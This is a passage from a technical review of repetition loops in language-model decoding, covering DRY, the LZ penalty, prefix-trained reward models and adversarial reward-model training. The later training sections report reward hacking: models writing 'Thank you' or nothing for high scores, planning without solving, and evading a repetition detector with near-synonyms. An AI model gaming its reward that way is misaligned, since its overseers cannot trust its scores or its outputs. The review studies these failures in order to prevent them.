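Blocking reduced repetition most, but a hard block also stops the model from reusing short sequences, which code, tables and calculations all require. The standard penalty also damaged formatting. In a blind comparison, people preferred DRY's formatting in 64% of pairs and the standard penalty's in 8%, and some noted that the standard penalty "broke bulleted lists".

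A control condition disturbed tokens as often as DRY did, but regardless of whether they extended a repeated passage. Repetition barely changed, at 12.1%. DRY's benefit therefore came from recognizing repeated passages rather than from disrupting the text in general.

### The LZ penalty and LoopGuard

*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) bases its penalty on file compression. A compressor such as LZ77 saves space by replacing a repeated passage with a short pointer to the earlier copy. At each step, the LZ penalty calculates how many extra bits each candidate token would need, multiplies that number by 0.15 and adds the result to the token's logit. A token that continues a repeated passage needs few extra bits, so its logit rises less than that of a token that hasn't appeared in the last 512 tokens.

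The LZ penalty was tested on two open reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The models answered graduate-level science questions and competition math problems, using up to 24,000 tokens. With the standard repetition penalty, up to about 4% of responses became degenerate at low temperatures. With the LZ penalty, the rate was effectively zero, even under greedy decoding, and accuracy did not drop.

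The frequency penalty failed because it grows with every use of a token, so in a long chain of reasoning it eventually suppresses spaces, full stops and other essential tokens. At a strength of 0.3, it lowers the logit of a token that has appeared 100 times by 30. QwQ-32B then repeated one token until the penalty became too large, and did the same with another.

Ginart and colleagues expect the LZ penalty to interfere when a user wants repetition, such as the letter "a" written 100 times. Its strength must also be set carefully, because 0.1 was sometimes too weak and 0.2 sometimes too strong.

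*LoopGuard*, which stopped most loops in the experiments described earlier, deletes the repeated ending from the stored context instead of penalizing tokens. It should therefore work even when the model is almost certain to choose the looping token. But it can't supply the missing knowledge or reasoning that may have started the loop, so the model could get stuck at the same point again.

### When a loop becomes inescapable

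Chen and Wang explain mathematically why some penalties fail. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 locks a position once the looping token's probability reaches 0.9. Subtracting a penalty of at most D from that token's logit raises that threshold, but locking can still occur.

| Largest penalty, D | Probability at which locking is certain |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.9945 |

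To see whether real loops reach these levels, they pasted up to 200 copies of sentences, list items, dialogue and code into the contexts of eleven models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. After 200 copies, the typical token's log odds of continuing the loop ranged from 6 to 18, depending on the model. Even a log odds of 6 is a probability of 0.9975.

With nucleus sampling alone, 71% to 100% of the repeated texts were still locked at the end. A presence penalty of 1 left 77% to 100% locked in ten of the eleven models. A frequency penalty that counted only the last 64 tokens left 56% to 99% locked in the same ten models. When the frequency penalty counted the whole context, it kept growing and eventually unlocked every text.

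A capped reward has the same weakness as a bounded penalty. With rewards between 0 and 2 and w = 1.5, its largest effect against a looping token is equivalent to D = 3. If nucleus sampling comes after the reward, a looping token that had a probability of 0.9945 before the reward is still the only one left to sample.

Bounded methods may still prevent loops. The LZ penalty is also bounded, and at a strength of 0.15 it can separate two tokens' scores by only about 2.7, yet it nearly eliminated loops. This is probably because it acts from the first repeats, before self-reinforcement has made the next copy almost certain, whereas Chen and Wang's analysis begins with a loop already in progress. A modest reward could help in the same way if it favors an exit early enough.

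### What DRY misses

DRY's penalty normally grows without a practical limit, but sequence breakers can cap it. If a looping line has at most six tokens between one breaker and the next, the matching run can't exceed five tokens, so the penalty never rises above 4.3, however often the line repeats. Short JSON records, dialogue and lines of settings often have this form.

Chen and Wang tested this by inserting a colon into repeated sentences at regular intervals. With six tokens between colons, 61% of the texts locked under nucleus sampling stayed locked under DRY. With eight tokens, only 0.2% did. When they inserted semicolons, which aren't breakers, none stayed locked. The same limit appeared in ordinary generation, where all 199 loops with DRY on had seven tokens or fewer between breakers.

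Their remedy penalizes a token by how often it has followed earlier occurrences of the last 24 tokens. If it has done so c times, and c is at least 2, the remedy subtracts 0.8 × 3^(c − 2) from the token's logit. The penalty is 0.8 after two recurrences, 7.2 after four and 65 after six, and breakers don't interrupt it. The table gives results for 1,800 structured outputs from five models.

| Method | Outputs with a loop | Loops that reached the length limit |
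|---|---|---|
| Developers' or standard settings | 348 | 319 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 |
| Count penalty alone | 92 | 1 |
| DRY and count penalty | 34 | 0 |

### Effects on mathematics, lists and copying

Chen and Wang found a much larger cost to DRY in mathematics than *Don't Repeat Yourself* did.

| Model and test | Without DRY | With DRY |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.4% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 83.0% | 68.8% |
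| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 83.4% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 50.2% | 38.8% |

Derivations constantly reuse expressions, and DRY penalizes even short matches with earlier text. In one case, Qwen derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but answered (a + 5)(a + 2). The models were also smaller than the 70-billion-parameter one in the other study, MATH-500 is harder than GSM8K, and DRY searched back 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. Shortening that range recovered 5 points for Qwen on MATH-500, but accuracy was still 9.2 points lower than without DRY. With the count penalty alone, accuracy stayed within about one point of the original on all four tests.

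DRY helped with lists. The share of requested items that the models produced rose from 34.0% to 40.5% for Qwen3-4B and from 66.1% to 71.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and fewer items were duplicates. Valid JSON also became more common. Removing the sequence breakers eliminated loops but cut the share of valid JSON from 31.1% to 17.8% for Qwen and from 26.7% to 11.1% for Llama.

DRY made models much worse at exact copying. Chen and Wang asked models to repeat sentences, paragraphs, choruses and fixed lines in functions or database queries. The models succeeded more than 90% of the time without DRY and about 10% with it. On a stricter set of copying tasks, using the count penalty alone recovered about half of the loss. The count penalty therefore looks like a safer choice than DRY for mathematics or code, although neither study measured whether generated programs ran correctly.

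### From exact copies to near-copies

A decoder can avoid a penalty on exact repeats by changing a word or a space. Chen and Wang saw this in tasks that required the same long note in every record. Under the DRY penalty, the models inserted extra spaces into later copies so the copies no longer matched exactly, and all of those tasks scored zero.

Adding the count penalty to DRY raised the share of structured outputs that had no exact loop but had more than half their lines nearly duplicated, from 8.9% to 12.2% for Qwen3-4B and from 17.8% to 19.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some exact loops had evidently become near-copies. But the total share of repetitive outputs, counting both kinds, still fell from 21.1% to 14.4% for Qwen and from 26.9% to 21.4% for Llama.

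This measure counts lines as near-duplicates only if at least 90% of their characters match, so it would miss a sentence rewritten in different words. *Don't Repeat Yourself* acknowledges that DRY doesn't address repetition of meaning. The reasoning models that kept rewording one fact could still do so under any of these penalties.

A reward model could make that more likely. Subtracting a penalty d from the looping token changes the earlier condition for greedy repetition to

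log[ p(a) / p(b) ] − d > w × [ r(b) − r(a) ]

After a ten-token match, DRY's penalty is about 70, and at w = 1.5 the looping token would need a reward lead of roughly 47 to cancel it. The penalty would almost certainly stop the exact copy. But if the reward model scores another polite sentence highly, it will probably score a reworded one highly too, and the penalty does nothing to discourage that. A test of DRY or the count penalty in a steered decoder would therefore need to measure paraphrased repetition as well as exact loops. It should also apply the penalty before choosing the top k candidates, so that penalized tokens don't take the place of tokens that would end the loop.

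## Which changes to training hold up?

In studies of reward-guided decoding, training the reward model on unfinished text usually raises the reward of the answers, but the way developers label that text can make the answers more repetitive. Most of the evidence on making reward models harder to exploit comes from reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling, and the methods that train a base model to repeat itself less are designed for ordinary decoding.

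### Labelling a prefix by its finished response

A reward model trained only on complete responses can give prefixes arbitrary scores, so Rashid and colleagues trained one on prefixes too. They cut both responses in a preference pair after the same number of tokens, i, and apply the usual loss to what remains:

loss = −log σ( r(x, first i tokens of y⁺) − r(x, first i tokens of y⁻) )

Each prefix gets the label of the response it came from, without being compared directly with other prefixes. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, applying σ to the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that a response starting with the first prefix beats one starting with the second in the preference data.

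The table compares average rewards, which come from a separate reward model trained on complete responses. UltraFeedback is a dataset of general instructions.

| Prompts and base model | *ARGS*, greedy | Prefix-trained, greedy | Prefix-trained, sampled | Best-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, GPT-2 Large | 1.57 | 2.06 | 2.36 | 2.20 |
| Helpful and harmless, Llama-2-7B | −0.97 | −0.97 | −0.88 | 0.17 |
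| UltraFeedback, Zephyr-7B | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 1.15 |

The gain is large only for the summaries, and part of it comes from sampling. On the helpful and harmless prompts, the standard errors are about 0.2, so the small difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, GPT-4 rated the sampled, prefix-trained version above *ARGS* in 73% of comparisons on summaries, but in only 49% on the helpful and harmless prompts, with 11% ties.

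The amount of prefix data also affected the results. With as many prefix pairs as complete pairs, the average reward for summaries was 1.64, hardly better than *ARGS*. With one and a half times as many prefix pairs as complete pairs, it was 2.32, and adding more changed it little.

Rashid and colleagues measured diversity by how much ten responses to the same prompt overlapped. The prefix-trained decoder's responses overlapped slightly less than those from top-k sampling (0.203 against 0.230). But ten responses that each looped on a different sentence would also overlap very little, so this measure can't detect loops.

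### What an inherited label gets wrong

Suppose a rejected answer begins well and goes wrong in its last paragraph. Every prefix of that answer counts as rejected, including the good opening. If many responses share the opening, such errors partly average out. But long prefixes are nearly unique, so their scores often depend on a single label.

Averaging doesn't fully solve the problem, because the score also depends on how often each continuation appears in the data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* gives an example with four responses and three comparisons. The best response, A, beats B, while B beats both C and D. A, C and D share an opening that B doesn't. The response with the shared opening wins only one of the three comparisons, so that opening's trained score is 0.69 (log 2) lower than that of B's opening. At w = 1.5, steering would multiply the odds of B's opening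 by 2.8, even though A has the shared opening.

I'd be wrong to call that score useless, however, if the decoder would usually continue the shared opening into C or D.

 The label is misleading only when the decoder could have found A.

A more direct test is to judge which prefix looks better on its own. *From Outcomes to Processes* ran this test on the helpful and harmless pairs, using GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 in place of human judges. The inherited labels agreed with those judgements less than 45% of the time after five tokens and less than 65% after 50. Reward models trained on complete responses agreed more than 65% of the time at every length, so the paper uses such a model to check the inherited labels.

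### Filtering the labels

*From Outcomes to Processes* aims for a property it calls score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must also score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. A decoder that always picked the highest-scoring token could then build the highest-scoring response.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict to be useful. Most openings can lead to both good and bad responses. If the best ending of each opening beats the worst ending of the other, the definition requires each opening to score at least as high as the other, so they must tie. A reward model that satisfied the definition exactly would give the decoder almost no guidance until late in the response.

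In practice, the method only approximates the property. It cuts each preference pair at several random lengths, then scores the prefixes with a second, usually larger reward model trained on complete responses. If this reference model scores the rejected response's prefix higher, the method discards the pair. The remaining pairs get more weight when the gap between their two scores is larger. For example, a pair with a gap of 3 points gets about 3.6 times the weight of one with a gap of 0.2.

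These are the results for greedy *ARGS* steering of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the helpful and harmless prompts. The last column is the share of answers that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered ones.

| Reward model's training | Average reward | At least as good as unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Complete responses | 2.72 | 52.7% |
| Prefixes with filtered labels | 2.85 | 55.3% |
| Prefixes with all inherited labels | 2.62 | 47.7% |

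Filtering brought a modest improvement, while training on every inherited label did worse than not training on prefixes at all.

The unfiltered labels also made text more repetitive. In a token-level beam search, which keeps the partial responses with the highest rewards after each token, removing the filter lowered the diversity score from 0.87 to 0.77. With a smaller Llama model, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.78. In one example of greedy steering, a recipe for scrambled eggs with tomatoes broke down into fragments and ended with "Stir stir stir. Serve serve serve."

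This is direct evidence that how a prefix scorer is trained can affect repetition in a steered decoder. However, the unsteered 8B model also had a diversity score of 0.77, so in that beam search the unfiltered labels removed a gain in diversity without making the text more repetitive than the base model's. One recipe is also not enough to establish how often such loops occur.

A second comparison helps locate the cause. The researchers cut responses either at random lengths or at every token, with the same number of training pairs. Cutting at every token draws those pairs from far fewer responses, which makes overfitting more likely. The table gives diversity scores for the 8B model.

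| Decoding method | Cut at random lengths | Cut at every token |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy *ARGS* | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Beam search over tokens | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Beam search over longer chunks | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Rejection sampling of segments | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Best-of-16 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-64 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

Diversity fell by 0.05 to 0.12 when the reward model scored prefixes, but by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it scored whole responses. Errors in prefix scores would produce this pattern, but the differences are small, and the decoders also differ in how many candidates they consider and how they choose among them.

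On grade-school math, better prefix scores mainly recovered accuracy that reward-guided decoding had lost. *ARGS* with an ordinary reward model lowered a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy from 54.0% to 45.5%, and filtered prefix training raised it to 52.5%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.0% and recovered to 61.0%. Using the prefix-trained reward model to choose the best of 16 whole answers still worked better, reaching 65.5% for the smaller model and 72.5% for the larger one.

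### Predicting the best possible ending

*Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* avoids prefix labels altogether. Its method, FaRMA, scores a prefix by the highest reward that any completion could reach. Training alternates between two losses. The first is the Bradley-Terry loss on complete responses. The second makes the value of each prefix match the value of its best next token:

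loss = ½ × [ V(prefix) − max V(prefix plus token) ]²

The maximum covers the whole vocabulary. Applying this one-token rule repeatedly carries the reward of the best ending back to the start of the response. The reward model scores every possible next token at once, so each step needs one call instead of one per candidate. On Reddit summaries, this cut the average number of reward-model calls per response from 597 to 53 and the total generation time from 32 minutes to 5.

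The average reward on those summaries was 2.05, compared with 1.56 for the earlier prefix-trained model and 1.46 for *ARGS*. On the dialogue prompts, the averages were 1.80, 1.63 and 1.41, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. The diversity measure again compared different responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't show whether any single response looped.

This target may not help with loops, because a looping prefix can still have an excellent ending if the text stops repeating at once, even when the base model is very unlikely to do that. Suppose leaving a loop now leads to a reward of 3. If the text repeats the sentence again, it has a 95% chance of staying in the loop, for a reward of −2, and a 5% chance of escaping later, for a reward of 2.5. The table shows how strongly each definition of value favors leaving.

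| Definition of value | Value of repeating | Lead for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −1.78 | 4.78 |
| Exact value, w = 1.5 | 0.52 | 2.48 |
| Highest reachable reward | 2.5 | 0.5 |

In the earlier example of greedy steering, a decoder that had written a sentence three times needed a lead of 1.18 to leave the loop. The average and the exact value would both end the loop, but the highest reachable reward would not. These numbers are invented, and nobody appears to have tested the prediction.

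### Learning from the steered decoder's own output

Value functions that predict average reward have a different weakness, because they usually learn from responses sampled from the base model, while steering produces text that the base model rarely generates. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by training the value function in rounds.

The first round samples four responses to each prompt from the base model, scores them with a reward model, and trains the value function to predict the final reward from every prefix. The second round trains the value function in the same way on responses sampled from the steered decoder, with w = 2, so it learns what happens when steering is on.

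The next table gives approximate average rewards from a beam search over blocks of tokens.

| Source of prefix scores | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model applied directly | 3.55 | 2.1 |
| Controlled decoding | 4.05 | 2.7 |
| Four samples per prompt, one round | 4.25 | 2.8 |
| Four samples per prompt, two rounds | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The second round made little difference to summaries but helped more with dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the two-round method's dialogue answers to the unsteered ones 77.5% of the time, and controlled decoding's answers 64.9% of the time. The gain also held when Liu and colleagues compared methods at the same KL divergence. On summaries, the other steering methods began to lose reward once the divergence passed about 0.4, while the two-round method still led at 0.8.

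If steering causes loops and the reward model scores them badly, the second round can in principle teach the value function to avoid the prefixes that lead to them. But the training responses are sampled, so they may contain few of the loops that greedy decoding would produce. The main results cover reward, divergence and GPT-4's preferences, not repetition.

### Teaching the reward model about its mistakes

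Better prefix scores don't help if the reward model overrates complete responses that loop. One remedy is to search for responses it overrates and train it to score them lower.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. The attacker must produce a response that the target reward model scores above the average ordinary response. It then earns

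target's score − λ × second reward model's score

where λ is usually greater than 1. The attacker therefore looks for text that the target scores highly and the second model scores badly. This worked more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of the successful responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

The researchers paired each such response with an ordinary one and labeled the ordinary one as preferred. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked. RLHF with the resulting reward models ran for three times as many steps without reward exploitation.

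The attacker gains nothing by finding faults that both reward models share, and a weakness for repetition could be one of them. With λ = 2, the attacker receives a reward of 4 for gibberish that scores 2 with the target model and −1 with the second, but −2 for a loop that scores 2 with both.

### Equal scores for paraphrases

*reWordBench* tests a gentler form of training. For each response y in the training data, a language model writes a paraphrase, y′. The reward model then learns to match the human score s while giving both versions similar scores:

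loss = ( r(x, y) − s )² + α × ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) )²

With α = 10, the reward model became less sensitive to many kinds of edits, including ones that weren't paraphrases. On ordinary chat comparisons, it was slightly less accurate than a standard reward model before such edits (90.5% versus 93.6%) but more accurate after them (82.6% versus 78.3%). When the researchers used each model to pick the best of 64 responses or to choose responses for fine-tuning, a language model judge preferred the new model's results in up to 59% of comparisons.

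Training the reward model to score paraphrases equally might help with loops that change their wording. A reward model that already penalizes an exact loop may learn to penalize reworded versions too, but if it overrates the exact loop, this training teaches it to overrate those versions as well. A language model asked to paraphrase a repetitive answer may also remove some of the repetition, and the loss would then teach the reward model to score the repetitive and cleaned-up versions alike.

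### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, update the reward during reinforcement learning because the next exploit may look nothing like the last one. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes a penalty for one of them. A second language model checks every new response against the current list of penalties, and each match lowers the response's reward by 0.5 points.

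They tested this on counselling conversations and short stories, and used separate benchmarks to judge quality.

| Training reward | Counselling: best, late | Stories: best, late |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69, 3.39 | 58.9, 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92, 3.84 | 62.1, 60.8 |

When training used the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while quality fell. About 60% of counselling replies came to start with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". These results show that reward optimization can make a model's output repetitive across responses even when no single response loops.

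Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model by adding about 15,000 pairs that marked the discovered habits as worse, then repeating the training. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on held-out pairs, and the language model still exploited it, mostly in new ways.

This result and the success of adversarial training measure different things, although they seem to conflict. Bukharin and colleagues found that exploitation took longer to appear, but they did not rule it out. Baldo and colleagues also chose the preferred responses partly for their high scores from the old reward model, which may have preserved that model's other faults.

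### Changing how step scores combine

Summing the scores of reasoning steps can reward a model for adding poor steps. The conditional reward model from Zhang, Shan and colleagues avoids this by multiplying probabilities, and models trained with it did not fall into loops.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) use the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive zero. In practice, they approximate the minimum with a weighted sum that gives nearly all the weight to the lowest scores.

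If a solution has five sound steps that each score 0.9 and the model adds 45 repeated steps, the minimum score stays at 0.9 when the repeated steps also score 0.9 and drops to 0.2 when they score 0.2. Repetition therefore can't raise the minimum, but it doesn't lower it if the reward model scores the repeated steps as highly as the original ones. The product of the scores would fall whether the repeated steps score 0.9 or 0.2.

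On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with summed scores collapsed after about 25 steps. The model learned to plan solutions without carrying them out, because the reward model scored planning steps highly. When training used the minimum score instead of the sum, average accuracy on five math benchmarks rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems raised it to 53.3%.

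Without those checked answers, the model still learned to exploit the reward after about 270 training steps. It wrote "Thank you", or nothing at all, and received a high score. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the reward model scoring each step without the steps that come after it. "Thank you" is harmless as one step of a solution, so it can score well even when no solution follows. Prefix scoring can therefore cause problems in training as well as in decoding.

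### Penalizing repetition in the training reward

Developers can also penalize repetition directly, but a model may learn to evade the detector. In another run by Cheng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B trained with checked answers and process rewards at double strength. At step 361, it began producing long, highly repetitive responses with correct final answers. These responses earned full marks from the answer checker, and accuracy collapsed within five training steps.

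The researchers then tried giving such responses zero for correctness. Their detector looked for exact matches between different parts of a response, so the model began to repeat itself in near-synonyms, and training still collapsed. Near-copies also limit how well repetition penalties work during decoding. The problem may be worse in training, because the model can learn a way around the penalty and use it on every prompt.

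A penalty can also discourage useful repetition. *HAPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reason more concisely, tried a penalty on repeated 3-grams. It shortened answers but lowered accuracy by about 5%, 8% and 9% on three math tests. A derivation has to reuse its variables and expressions, and three tokens are too few to distinguish this reuse from a loop.

The design of the main reward may matter as much as an explicit penalty. Standard rubric-based training made the Qwen3-4B model more repetitive, while training with a curriculum, a planned progression in what the model trains on, made it less repetitive than before training. All of these results come from changing a model's weights, so the same rewards might have different effects in a steered decoder.

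### Training the base model not to loop

The oldest approach leaves the reward alone and changes the language model. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training in 2019. Ordinary training raises the probability of the correct next token. Unlikelihood training also lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, by adding this term for each such token c, unless c is the correct next token:

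−log( 1 − p(c) )

The term is 0.11 when p(c) is 0.1 and 2.3 when it is 0.9, so the penalty is largest when the model is most likely to repeat a token. However, this version penalizes every earlier token, including common words that any text must reuse. A second version samples text from the model and penalizes only tokens that belong to repeated n-grams.

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the self-reinforcement effect and designed a training method to reverse it. They build artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times, then train the model to make each token less probable in every new copy. If the target is half the previous probability, a token that starts at 0.8 should fall to 0.4 in the next copy and 0.2 in the one after. The method targets the growth in probability that keeps a decoder in a loop, rather than the reuse of individual words.

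Later work suggests that training could be even more selective. In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, replacing two tokens at the start of a loop removed more than half of the repetition under greedy decoding. Training the model to choose differently at those points might leave useful copying intact. That would be an advantage over blocking attention to repeated phrases, which made the model in Li and colleagues' experiment worse at predicting human text.

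Steering normally leaves the base model's weights alone, so changing them gives up some of its convenience. But it could make a modest reward much more effective. In the earlier example with w = 1.5, the decoder needed a reward lead of 2.57 to leave a loop after six copies, because the repeating token had a probability of 0.95 and the exit token 0.02. If training kept those probabilities at 0.45 and 0.30, a lead of 0.27 would be enough, however many copies the text contained.
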